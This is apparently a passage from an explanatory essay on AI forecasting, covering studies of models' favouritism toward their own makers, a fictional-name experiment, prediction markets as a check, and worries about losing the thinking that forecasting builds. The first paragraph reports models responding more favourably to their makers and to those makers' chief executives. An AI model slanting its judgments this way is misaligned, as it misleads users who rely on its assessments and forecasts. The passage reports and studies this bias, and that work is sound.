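Favouritism is easier to see in how models treat news. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how favourably models respond to controversies about their own makers and about other companies. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is even-handed and 1 means always favouring the maker and never anyone else. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models associated their own makers and chief executives with good words more than they did competitors and their chief executives. When researchers told the models they were a fictional system called Kingo,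 the models favoured Kingo's fictional maker instead. At least part of the bias therefore depends on the name a model is given, so a company that builds a forecasting aid on someone else's model could reduce the bias by changing or removing that name.

Astral Codex Ten proposes prediction markets as a further check. If two companies' AI forecasters disagree, people can trust the one that makes money betting against the other, or ignore both and use the market price. Astral Codex Ten expects hundreds of AI agents to bet on each question and bring the market's error close to the minimum possible. But agents that run on similar models would share many errors, so adding more of them would help less than this prediction suggests.

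Markets, like scores, can't test forecasts of human extinction. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so its price would be close to zero whatever the risk. A market could reveal that a company's models exaggerate next year's AI progress, but not that they understate the risk of extinction, and the company has the most reason to influence forecasts of that risk.

#### Losing the thinking along with the work

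Harford (2026) raises a different worry in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Making a forecast, like writing a student essay, is often valuable because of the thinking it requires. Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that people who compete in forecasting tournaments tend to become less politically polarised. Harford argues that this is because nobody forecasts well with a closed mind. People who copy an AI's number get the accuracy without that practice, and may remain as polarised as before.

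Most of the public loses little by asking an AI for a probability. Few people enter forecasting tournaments, so the AI's answer usually replaces a quick guess or no estimate at all. Officials and company planners have more to lose, because working through possible futures together makes experts and decision-makers think about events they would rather ignore. Getting a probability in five minutes gives them an excuse to skip that discussion.
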